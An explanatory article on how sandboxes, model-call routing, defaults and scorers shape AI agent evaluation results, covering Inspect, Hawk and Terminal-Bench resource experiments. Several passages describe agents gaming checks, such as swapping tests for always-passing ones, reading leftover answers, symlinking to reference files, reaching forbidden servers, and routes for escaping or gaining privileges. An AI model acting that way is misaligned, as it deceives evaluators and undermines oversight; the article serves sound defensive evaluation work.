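# Evaluating AI agents in sandboxes with model-graded scoring: how the sandbox, the route of model calls and the grader affect results

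## How a sandboxed agent evaluation works and what makes its result valid

An agent evaluation tests how well a language model carries out multi-step tasks that require tools, such as fixing a bug in a program, finding a figure on a website or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the scaffold turns it into an agent by sending it the task and a list of tools, running the tool calls in its responses, and returning the results for the next step. Some of those calls execute code that nobody has reviewed, so evaluators run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. When the agent stops, a scorer marks the work as a success or a failure, and the agent's score is the share of successes.

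The harness consists of the scaffold, the sandbox, the connection to the model, the scorer and the logs. A score depends on both the model and the harness, though people usually read it as a property of the model. A tight memory limit, an altered request setting or a lenient scorer can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### One task from start to finish

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its documentation page *Sandboxing* includes a short example task. The model must determine whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt". Its only tool lists the files in a directory, and the reference answer is "Yes".

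The run begins on the host, the machine and process that run the evaluation. The host creates a container, an isolated group of processes that shares a kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine it runs on. Docker is the usual tool for this, though Inspect also supports virtual machines. These are simulated computers with their own kernels, so they separate the agent more strongly from the host. The host copies bar.txt into the container. Each test item gets a new sandbox, so files left from one attempt cannot affect another.

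The scaffold then calls the model by sending the question and a description of the tool to a model service outside the sandbox. If the model's response requests a directory listing, the tool's code runs on the host and passes one command, "ls", into the container. The scaffold adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when the run reaches a time or length limit. The scorer then checks whether the answer includes the word "Yes". The harness keeps a transcript of all the model calls, tool calls and results.

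Inspect handles two kinds of error in this loop differently. Some are an ordinary part of working on a computer, such as a command that times out or a file that the agent has no permission to read. Inspect can report these to the model, which may recover in its next step. If the connection to a remote container is lost, however, Inspect doesn't report the error to the model, and the attempt ends without a normal result. A run that ends because the harness failed is an infrastructure error.

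In the file-listing task, the scorer needs only the final answer. In many other tasks, it has to inspect the environment after the agent finishes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight. The scorer has to check whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Where the agent runs

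In the file-listing task, the scaffold runs on the host and only its commands enter the sandbox. The other common layout puts the whole agent inside the sandbox, so its model calls have to leave the sandbox but its commands don't. In Harbor, the harness that runs the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, agents of the first kind are "external" and those of the second are "installed". According to Harbor's documentation, most agents are integrated by installation.

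Installing an agent inside the container lets evaluators test the same program its users run. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, are finished programs with their own prompts, loops and tools for reading and editing the files around them. To run either one from the host, an evaluator would have to rebuild those tools to act on a remote container, and would then be testing the rebuilt version. Terminal-Bench recommends installing the agent in the container as the most straightforward approach for any agent that installs from the command line. This approach also makes comparison easier. The tidyverse project, which maintains software for the statistical language R, offers both agents in its evaluation package so that users can compare them with their own agents under the same scorer.

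An installed agent still needs to call a model, but the sandbox often has no internet connection. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a package that makes Claude Code and Codex CLI available in Inspect, solves this with Inspect's bridge. According to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, a proxy inside the container receives the agent's model calls and relays each one to the model that the evaluator chose. The agent may therefore run with a different model or different settings from those in its own configuration. Agents written in Python can also run in the same process as Inspect. UK AISI warns against this option for adversarial models, because it gives the agent and its tools access to the host's network and files.

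### Three ways to score, and what a score should mean

Scorers work in three main ways. The simplest is exact matching, which compares the agent's answer, or the final state of a database, with a reference. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unforeseen format. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference text, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. For programming tasks, evaluators usually run tests on the agent's code. Tests allow for many correct solutions, but they catch only the faults their author thought to check. Where neither method fits, as with a long written report, evaluators use a grader, a second language model that judges the work against a criterion such as a reference answer or a rule.

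Graders also make mistakes. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang describes a task from WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on website tasks. The task asked for the duration of a route, and the agent answered "45 + 8 minutes". The benchmark marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. This is a false pass, where failed work is scored as a success. The reverse is a false fail.

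Validity and reliability, two older ideas from measurement theory, help to sort such faults. A score is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same score. A test can be reliable without being valid, as when a scorer makes the same mistake every time and so produces stable but wrong scores.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the validity of an agent evaluation into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task targets. Outcome validity means that the score correctly shows whether the agent solved it. An evaluation needs both. The file-listing task has weak task validity because a model can pass by answering "Yes" without looking at the directory. This hardly matters in a demonstration,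 but published benchmarks have had the same fault.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two questions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 items that also covers how benchmark developers report results. They drew it from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. They then applied it to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

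The most striking case is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts the attempt as a success if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 35%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, but on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and 50 out of 100 for outcome validity. Either label is defensible. The task is at fault because an agent can pass without knowing the rules, and the outcome check is at fault because it doesn't distinguish a reasoned refusal from inaction. The counts of seven and seven therefore depend partly on how the auditors classified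 such faults.

Other faults came from the sandbox. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password stopped an agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so it could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. In KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors, earlier researchers had found correct answers left in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. KernelBench's tests were also too narrow, because they varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

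Errors can also lower an agent's score. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, relied on live websites, and by the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points, the largest drop possible given that the broken tasks made up about 28% of the section.

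The team that wrote the checklist also used it to repair its own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker adds a SLEEP command to a database query and infers the contents of the database from the delay. CVE-Bench used to look for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by placing the command in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. Another set of tasks required the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, which is not a strong reasoner, kept succeeding at one of the harder tasks. They found that agents were contacting the server directly over the Docker network.

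The abstract of the checklist paper reports that the repair brought a 33% reduction in overestimated performance. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that the database fix affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%, while the server fix affected three tasks and lowered them by up to 10%. The 33% is thus the largest drop from a single fix, not the average error of the old benchmark.

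### How far chance can move a score

Even a valid evaluation gives a somewhat different score each time, because models normally choose their words with some randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If every task ends in success or failure, the standard error of the success rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

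sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. For 200 tasks and a rate of 60% this gives sqrt(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 53% to 67%.

Suppose a second agent scores 65% on the same 200 tasks. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, and a lead of 5 points could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, which is still too large to establish the lead.

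Running each task several times also reduces the standard error. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Adding more runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent of one another. In a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gave. The formula can also understate the error in agent benchmarks that take many tasks from one software project. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of error bar for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. If an agent passed all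 20, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty about the agent's true pass rate.

Even a correctly calculated error bar does not account for a fault in the harness. An agent that does nothing on τ-bench would score 38% on the airline tasks every time, so repeating the run would not reveal the fault.

### Runs that produce no result

A score also depends on how the evaluator treats runs that don't finish. Suppose that of 100 runs, 50 succeed, 44 fail and 6 crash. The success rate is 50% (50/100) if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures and 53.2% (50/94) if it leaves them out. If all six had finished, the rate would have been between 50% and 56%.

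In Inspect, the evaluator makes this choice in the settings. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that by default the whole evaluation stops at the first such error. The evaluator can instead tolerate some errors, in which case Inspect leaves the crashed runs out of the score, or can have Inspect score whatever the agent had done before the crash. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one grader response that the software could not interpret. Inspect reports a score of 1/2. If the error happened while the agent was working, and the evaluator chose to score the unfinished work and found it wrong, Inspect reports 1/3. In both cases Inspect leaves out the unusable grader response, but it would count an unusable answer from the agent as wrong.

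The fairer figure depends on why the runs crashed. A network failure has nothing to do with the agent's ability, so counting it against the agent understates that ability. But if the agent wrote a program that used up all the memory, leaving the run out hides a real failure. Crashes may also cluster in the hardest tasks, which would make the remaining 94 an easier test than the original 100.

Rerunning crashed tasks can introduce its own bias. If a bug crashes the agent only on certain kinds of input, tasks with those inputs get extra attempts and so more chances to succeed. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators who use retries to check whether results on the retried tasks differ significantly from the others.

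## Inspect's sandboxes and what their defaults do to a score

In Inspect, an evaluator can switch a tool's commands from a Docker container on a laptop to a cloud service or a virtual machine by changing one setting, without changing the tool. This works because the tool reaches all of them through the same few functions. But the sandboxes differ in ways that can turn a success into a failure, and some of Inspect's defaults can do the same within a single sandbox.

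### What runs inside the sandbox

Tools, agents and scorers can all call the three main sandbox functions. exec() runs a command in the sandbox and returns its ordinary output, its error messages and whether it succeeded. read_file() reads a file from the sandbox, and write_file() writes one to it.

As in the file-listing task, the code of the tools, agents and scorers runs on the host. UK AISI warns that only the work this code requests through these functions happens in the sandbox. If a tool fetches a web page with ordinary Python code, the request leaves from the host and can succeed even if the sandbox has no network. Inspect's standard web_search() tool also bypasses the sandbox.

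Several model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, maintains Hawk, a platform for running Inspect evaluations. According to *Isolation Levels*, part of Hawk's documentation, evaluators should treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. To test what a model can do offline, an evaluator therefore has to check every tool as well as the sandbox.

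Scorers reach into the sandbox from outside, so the user account they use there also matters. If the reference answer sits in the agent's container, in a file that only root (the account with full access) can read, an agent running as an ordinary user could replace its own answer file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) to the reference answer. A scorer reading as root would follow the link, find the correct answer and record a false pass. Inspect uses the sandbox's default user, which may be root, unless the scorer names one. UK AISI therefore advises authors to name the agent's own user when they read files on its behalf, because Inspect then applies that user's permissions to the link's target as well. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a safer layout, in which reference solutions and hidden tests sit in a second container that has no network and that the harness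 can reach but the agent can't.

### The eight providers

Inspect has two built-in sandbox providers, and six more come as separate packages. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, UK AISI maintains the packages for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and Proxmox, which manages virtual machines. Meridian Labs maintains those for the cloud services Daytona and Modal. Modal runs its containers under gVisor, a program that acts as their kernel.

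Five of the eight providers accept Docker configuration files. A Dockerfile lists the steps for building an image, the stored file system from which a container starts. A Compose file defines one or more containers and can set their memory, processors and network.

| Provider | Where the agent's commands run | Accepts Docker files | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| local | In the evaluation's own file system | No | No isolation, so suitable only if the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox |
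| Docker | In containers, usually on the evaluator's machine | Yes | Containers share that machine's kernel |
| Kubernetes | In containers on a cluster | Yes | Containers share a kernel unless the task or the operator chooses stronger isolation |
| Daytona | In Daytona's cloud | Yes | Error messages arrive mixed with ordinary output |
| Modal | In Modal's cloud, under gVisor | Yes | One container per task |
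| Proxmox | In virtual machines on a Proxmox server | No | Tasks written for Docker need a new setup |
| Vagrant | In virtual machines, on any software that Vagrant supports | No | Tasks written for Docker need a new setup |
| OpenShell | In NVIDIA's OpenShell sandboxes, which restrict file and network access | Yes | On Kubernetes, the agent's container needs extra system privileges |

If the author doesn't supply an image, the software the agent starts with depends on the provider. Docker uses the official image for Python 3.12. The default image in Meridian Labs' *Daytona* includes data-analysis and machine-learning packages such as pandas and torch. An agent analyzing a spreadsheet could use pandas immediately on Daytona, but in Docker without a network it would have to write more of the code itself. On Modal, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, the default image uses the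 same Python version as the evaluator's computer, so two people who run the same task can give the agent different versions of Python.

The error messages a model sees can also depend on the sandbox. In the file-listing task, if the "ls" command fails, the tool sends the model the command's error message. With Docker, the model might learn that the directory doesn't exist and try another one. Daytona merges error messages into the ordinary output, so exec() always returns an empty error message. With the same tool, the model would then see that the command failed but not the reason.

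### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The providers also differ in how strongly they isolate the agent from the host machine. Programs make system calls to the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. In an ordinary container, these calls go to the host's kernel, which other containers also use. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a flaw in that kernel, or in the software that starts the containers, could let a process escape its container and affect the whole machine.

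gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls itself. It re-creates much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary program, so the agent's commands have little direct contact with the real one. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* rates a virtual machine, with its own kernel, as stronger isolation than gVisor. OpenShell works differently. According to NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology*, a supervisor applies limits on files, network and processes within the agent's own group of containers, which is why the agent's container needs extra privileges. NVIDIA notes that a cluster can add a virtual machine around the whole arrangement.

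Stronger isolation tends to make the sandbox less like an ordinary computer. On Google's service, programs that make many small requests to the kernel may need more computing power under gVisor, and the network tools ping and tcpdump don't work without an extra permission. Meridian Labs' *Modal* reports a larger restriction: Modal's gVisor setup blocks the operations that Docker uses to connect containers, so the provider rejects any task with more than one container. This rules out many cybersecurity tasks, where the agent works in one container and attacks a server in another. The restriction is specific to Modal's setup, since gVisor's *Docker in a GKE sandbox* shows how to run Docker inside gVisor on Google's service. Daytona supports multi-container tasks by running Docker inside a single cloud sandbox, although startup can take 30 seconds or more.

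gVisor may make some cybersecurity tasks impossible, because an attack on a flaw in the host's kernel runs against gVisor's replacement kernel instead. METR found that gVisor can also look less secure than an ordinary container from the inside, which matters when an evaluation tests whether an agent can escape. For example, an agent can write to a control file that would normally be locked, but the file is only gVisor's imitation and writing to it never affects the host. A scorer that counted this as an escape would record a false pass, so METR advises evaluators to judge whether the agent reached the host.

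Network scans can also mislead an agent. In one of Hawk's virtual-machine configurations, a proxy accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so an agent scanning a server's ports (the numbered channels on which programs accept connections) sees every port as open.

METR documents other compatibility problems with Hawk's two kinds of virtual machine, Nitro Sandboxes and Kata. Programs built for 32-bit processors don't run on Kata, and they run on Nitro only if the operator or evaluator enables them. On Nitro, the Chromium browser fails to start unless the user turns off Chromium's own sandbox. An agent might fail a web task on Nitro because it didn't know it could do this.

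Kata can also slow down work that starts many programs one after another, such as compiling software in sequence. METR measured a loop of program starts on half a processor. The loop ran about 410 starts a second on Kata's open network setting, but only about 35 on its most restrictive setting, where each start waits until the system has recorded it. At those rates, 10,000 starts would take about 24 seconds on the open setting and nearly five minutes on the restrictive one, so with a two-minute command limit, the same correct work would time out only on the restrictive setting. The gap depends heavily on the workload, though. With eight loops at once, the rates were about 360 and 190, and with 64 they were equal.

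These differences give good reason to expect an effect on scores, but METR measured how long programs took to start, not how often agents succeeded. Neither METR's documentation nor UK AISI's isolates the runtime's effect by comparing an agent's results on the same tasks in an ordinary container, under gVisor and in a virtual machine. A fair comparison would also have to hold memory and processor limits constant, because on Nitro a program can never exceed its allotted resources, even briefly, and experiments with Terminal-Bench have shown that resource limits alone can affect scores.

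### Defaults that can change a result

By default, Inspect's exec() returns at most 10 MB from each output stream. If a command writes more, the built-in providers discard the beginning and keep the end, but exec() still reports success. UK AISI set the limit because output this long usually means a program is stuck, and storing all of it could exhaust memory.

The loss is harmless if the scorer needs only a summary at the end. But if a test program produces a 12 MB report in JSON, a structured text format, exec() drops the first 2 MB, including the opening bracket. The scorer then can't parse the report and may mark correct work as wrong. A scorer that instead searches the text for failed tests will miss any in the discarded part and may pass faulty work. read_file() has a higher limit of 100 MB and raises an error when a file exceeds it, so UK AISI recommends writing very long output to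 a file for the scorer to read.

Inspect may also run a command more than once. Container services sometimes fail to respond, so Inspect lets a provider retry a command that timed out, at most twice and for no more than 60 seconds each time. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes two kinds of timeout for Docker. If the command reaches its deadline inside the container, the provider reports a timeout and doesn't retry. If Docker doesn't respond to the host in time, the provider may retry the command, even though the first run may have finished or may still be going.

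Retrying a command that adds an order to a database could add a second order. A scorer that expects one order would then fail the agent for something the harness did. Authors can prevent this by turning off retries for commands with side effects. Commands without side effects, such as listing a directory, can safely run twice.

Programming benchmarks often run the agent's program with a time limit and count an overrun as a wrong answer, so a correct program may be marked wrong if Docker stalls. Inspect now lets sandbox providers attach a reason to each timeout. A scorer can then count a timeout as wrong only if the program was too slow, and treat it as an infrastructure error if the sandbox was unresponsive. Some providers don't give a reason, so the evaluator has to make the same choice about their timeouts as about crashed runs.

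Running too many sandboxes at once makes such stalls more likely. Inspect's default maximum for Docker is two sandboxes per available processor. UK AISI warns that running more than the container service can handle leads to instability and failed evaluations. Raising the maximum to save time may therefore also change the score.

The choice of sandbox can also decide whether the model can recover from an error, since Inspect ends the attempt if the sandbox itself fails. If a program in an ordinary container uses too much memory, the system may stop only that program, and the agent can try again with less data. On Kata, the host may shut down the entire virtual machine, which ends the attempt with an infrastructure error. Heavy disk use can cause the same shutdown, because Kata counts the host's disk cache towards the memory limit. If the evaluator leaves out crashed runs, the score doesn't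 reflect a mistake that the agent might have corrected in an ordinary container.

Finally, the sandbox can change between two runs of the same evaluation. Inspect identifies its default image by a tag, "python:3.12-bookworm", which the publisher can later attach to a newer image. A rerun months later may therefore use different system libraries, and a test that depends on an old version may start to fail, much as changes to live websites broke tasks in OSWorld. An author can avoid this by identifying the image with a digest, a code calculated from its contents, but then has to update the digest to receive security fixes.

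### How a memory limit can open the internet

The default with perhaps the largest potential effect concerns the network. Consider an author who writes a programming task with a Dockerfile but no Compose file. Inspect generates a Compose file itself and includes the line "network_mode: none", which cuts the container off from all networks. The author finds that the tests need more memory and adds this file to the task's folder:

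```yaml
services:
  default:
    build: .
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    mem_limit: 2gb
```

The compose file sets a 2 GB memory limit and a `command` that only keeps the container running. It has no network setting. Inspect finds this file automatically and uses it instead of the one it would have generated, which blocks network access. Docker then applies its own default, a private network with outgoing internet access, so the agent can download packages or search for a published solution.

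Nothing fails, so the author gets no warning. If the success rate rises, the agent may have found the answers online, but the author could easily credit the extra memory. In 2026, evaluators discovered that agents in some cybersecurity tests had internet access they weren't supposed to have. The author can restore the ban by adding "network_mode: none" to the file. If a task needs several containers to communicate, an internal network connects them without giving them internet access.

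The same file has different effects with other providers. On Hawk's Kubernetes provider, a container has no internet access unless someone grants it, a default METR chose deliberately. Modal allows access unless the file blocks it. On Daytona, access depends on the customer's subscription. Sandboxes on the two lower tiers can reach only a list of essential services, including GitHub and the Python package index, while those on the two higher tiers can reach the whole internet. An author could therefore confirm on Hawk that a task's agent is offline and publish the file, but other evaluators who ran it in Docker would give their agents internet access.

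A network rule can also be too strict. At Hawk's higher isolation level, the evaluator's list of permitted websites replaces the task's own, and Hawk reports no error if the new list omits a site from the old one. If an agent needs an omitted site to install a package, its connection fails during the task, which looks like the agent's failure although the evaluator caused it. METR advises evaluators to launch one small run first and check what the sandbox can reach.

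### Matching isolation to risk

Because stronger isolation has these drawbacks, evaluators need a way to decide how much a task requires. UK AISI released a toolkit for this on August 7, 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes its three plugins and a guide for choosing between them. Docker Compose is the simplest to start with, Kubernetes supports larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

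The guide divides isolation into three parts, which evaluators can set separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the agent from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can contact. A programming agent might need to install packages from one website but pose little danger to the host, so an ordinary container with a short list of permitted sites could be enough. An agent whose task is to break out of its container needs a much stronger barrier, even if it has no network access.

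UK AISI intends technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the evaluation to make these choices together, case by case. When it released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents might damage systems by accident, but it was also running more evaluations that deliberately tested whether agents could escape. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for that ability. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and issues every command from there, which helps with both risks. UK AISI recognizes that an agent might still craft output that attacks Inspect's Python code on the host.

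The toolkit's settings affect many organizations' results. UK AISI has helped METR, the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, and the AI safety organization Apollo Research adopt its sandbox providers. According to UK AISI, Apollo gave up its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because of Inspect's secure sandboxes.

METR applies the same principle on Hawk with two levels of isolation. At the "standard" level, the agent usually works in an ordinary container, and the task's author decides what the agent can reach. METR recommends the "strict" level for every evaluation that can run on it. At this level, the evaluator controls the network, programs can't gain extra privileges, and the sandbox runs under gVisor or in a virtual machine. If Hawk can't apply one of these controls, it doesn't start the evaluation, so the evaluator doesn't get weaker isolation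 without knowing it.

Tasks that need a GPU are an exception, because none of Hawk's stronger runtimes can provide one. An evaluator can permit an ordinary container for that part of the task. METR suggests compensating by removing internet access, monitoring the agent more closely or having a person approve its actions.

With Docker, the evaluator has to provide more of this protection. UK AISI warns against relying on an ordinary user account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain root access inside its container. By default, Inspect does close one route out of the container by blocking write access to folders on the host. With write access to the task's folder, an agent could rewrite the Compose file and give itself more privileges in later attempts.

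## Terminal-Bench under different memory and processor limits

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to do, such as compiling a large program or recovering an archive's password. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the agent's work (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, *Terminal-Bench*, 2026). The benchmark also recommends how many processors and how much memory to provide for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports an experiment that changed only how much of these resources the agent could use. The same model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

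### One number, two limits

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a Kubernetes cluster and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how the cluster enforced the recommended amounts. For each resource, a container service has a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves for the container from the start, and a kill limit, at which it stops the container. An example task file from Harbor gives only one value for each resource, such as 1 processor and 2 GB of memory. Anthropic's cluster used each task's recommended value as both the allocation and the kill limit.

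Suppose an agent with 2 GB of memory compiles a program, and the compilation mostly needs 1.5 GB but reaches 2.1 GB for a second. If the kill limit is also 2 GB, the system kills the container, which ends the run. If the kill limit is 6 GB, the run continues. The official leaderboard used a sandbox provider that tolerated such brief peaks, so the same task files produced fewer crashes there. When a program tries to exceed its processor limit, the system usually just slows it down, so the agent loses time but the run continues.

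### Six settings for the same model

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting, 1x, used the recommended amounts as both the allocation and the kill limit, and the loosest had no cap.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
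| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Infrastructure errors fell between 1x and 3x. If the limits had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be less than 0.001.

Raising the limits from 1x to about 3x mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate barely changed. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't heading towards a correct solution when it ran out of resources.

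Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of that gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to solutions that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. The tasks that improved included compile-compcert, which involves compiling a large program, and rstan-to-pystan, which involves converting statistical code from R to Python.

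The overall gain is better established than the turning point at 3x. Anthropic gives no p-value for the step from 3x to no cap, but its p-value of 0.40 for the gain of about 2 points between 1x and 3x implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. If the step from 3x to no cap has a similar error, its gain of almost 4 points would have a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence. With the same error, the true gain between 1x and 3x could be anywhere from zero to several points. The tests also scaled each task's memory and processors by the same multiplier, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

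### When a memory limit changes the test

In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing pandas, networkx and scikit-learn, the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the installation uses up the container's memory and the system kills it before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory, so the memory limit determines which approach succeeds.

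Such a crash looks like an infrastructure error, although the agent's choice of method caused it. Whether it should count as a failure depends on the evaluation's purpose. A company that plans to run agents on small machines needs to know which ones can work within 2 GB. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can fit a Bayesian network at all would learn more from a generous limit. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, but a reader can't tell which one a score measures unless the evaluator publishes the resource settings.

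Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models, and more resources helped each time, though by different amounts. It also tested the effect of memory on SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software. On 227 problems with 10 attempts each, the score rose steadily with memory but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

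Anthropic gives no p-value for the SWE-bench result. With 2,270 attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference on these problems could be as high as 1.5 points. It is probably lower, since agents tend to solve some problems every time and others never. The steady rise makes a real effect more plausible, but its size is still uncertain.

### Time limits and slow responses

Most agent evaluations also limit time, and a slow harness uses up some of it. If an agent makes 100 model calls and each response takes three seconds longer than usual, it loses five minutes, which was the entire time limit for most Terminal-Bench tasks in 2025.

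Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day. It suspects that the model service responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. A model's developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its evaluations. Outside evaluators usually can't, so Anthropic suggests running an evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers already treated time as part of a task's difficulty. Their *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they withdrew an entry by OpenBlock Labs that would have taken first place. The company had given its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task, which lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for 3. The maintainers believed that it had acted in good faith. OpenBlock Labs soon resubmitted results with the correct limits, and OB-1 still came first, though the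 extra time may have raised its original score.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same OpenAI model. Replacing OpenAI's Codex CLI with Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. They concluded that agents using Terminus 2 had looked less capable because they were running out of time.

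### Is 3 points the right threshold?

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the entries ran under the same documented settings. Terminal-Bench scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and simple confidence intervals span another 1 to 2 points. Adding the two makes sense because a difference in memory limits affects every run and doesn't average out.

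Many leaderboard gaps are smaller than this. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the top two entries were 0.3 points apart, with margins of error of 2.2 and 2.0 points. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, publishes results for the newer version 4.0 in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The margins of error there are mostly about 3 points, and each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so a 3-point lead could be due to chance even under identical settings.

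Gaps larger than three points can also come from differences in setup. The extremes in Anthropic's tests were 6 points apart, and the difference between the two scaffolds was far greater. Three points is a reasonable threshold for entries with moderately different resources, but it is too low if one entry had no memory cap or much more time.

The advice also depends on whether two entries ran under the same settings. If they didn't, an effect on a single model is enough to distort the comparison. If they did, the limit changes the ranking only if some models benefit more from extra resources than others. Anthropic gives little evidence on whether they do. Its main experiment used one Claude model, and it doesn't report how much the effect varied among other Claude models. It says other developers' models seem to follow the same trend, but it hasn't tested them rigorously. The models' different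 habits in bn-fit-modify suggest that they would gain unequally, but one task isn't enough to tell how much this affects a whole benchmark.

Buchanan and colleagues provide some evidence from a wider range of agents. They repaired 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of which had too few resources, and compared 19 agents before and after. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that faulty tasks lower scores much more than they change the order of agents that clearly differ in ability. The correlation is weaker evidence about agents of similar ability, because nine neighboring pairs among the 19 could all trade places and it would still be 0.984.

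### A developer's settings in practice

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, gave its agents far more resources on Terminal-Bench than on other benchmarks because, it said, Terminal-Bench tasks need more. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 32 processors, 48 GB of memory and a three-hour limit for each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. Each task on its three other agent benchmarks, all variants of SWE-bench, had 2 processors and 8 GB. For a task that specifies 1 processor and 2 GB, as in Harbor's example file, Poolside's Terminal-Bench settings provide 32 times the processors and 24 times the memory. Anthropic's results suggest that this much extra capacity can do more than prevent crashes.

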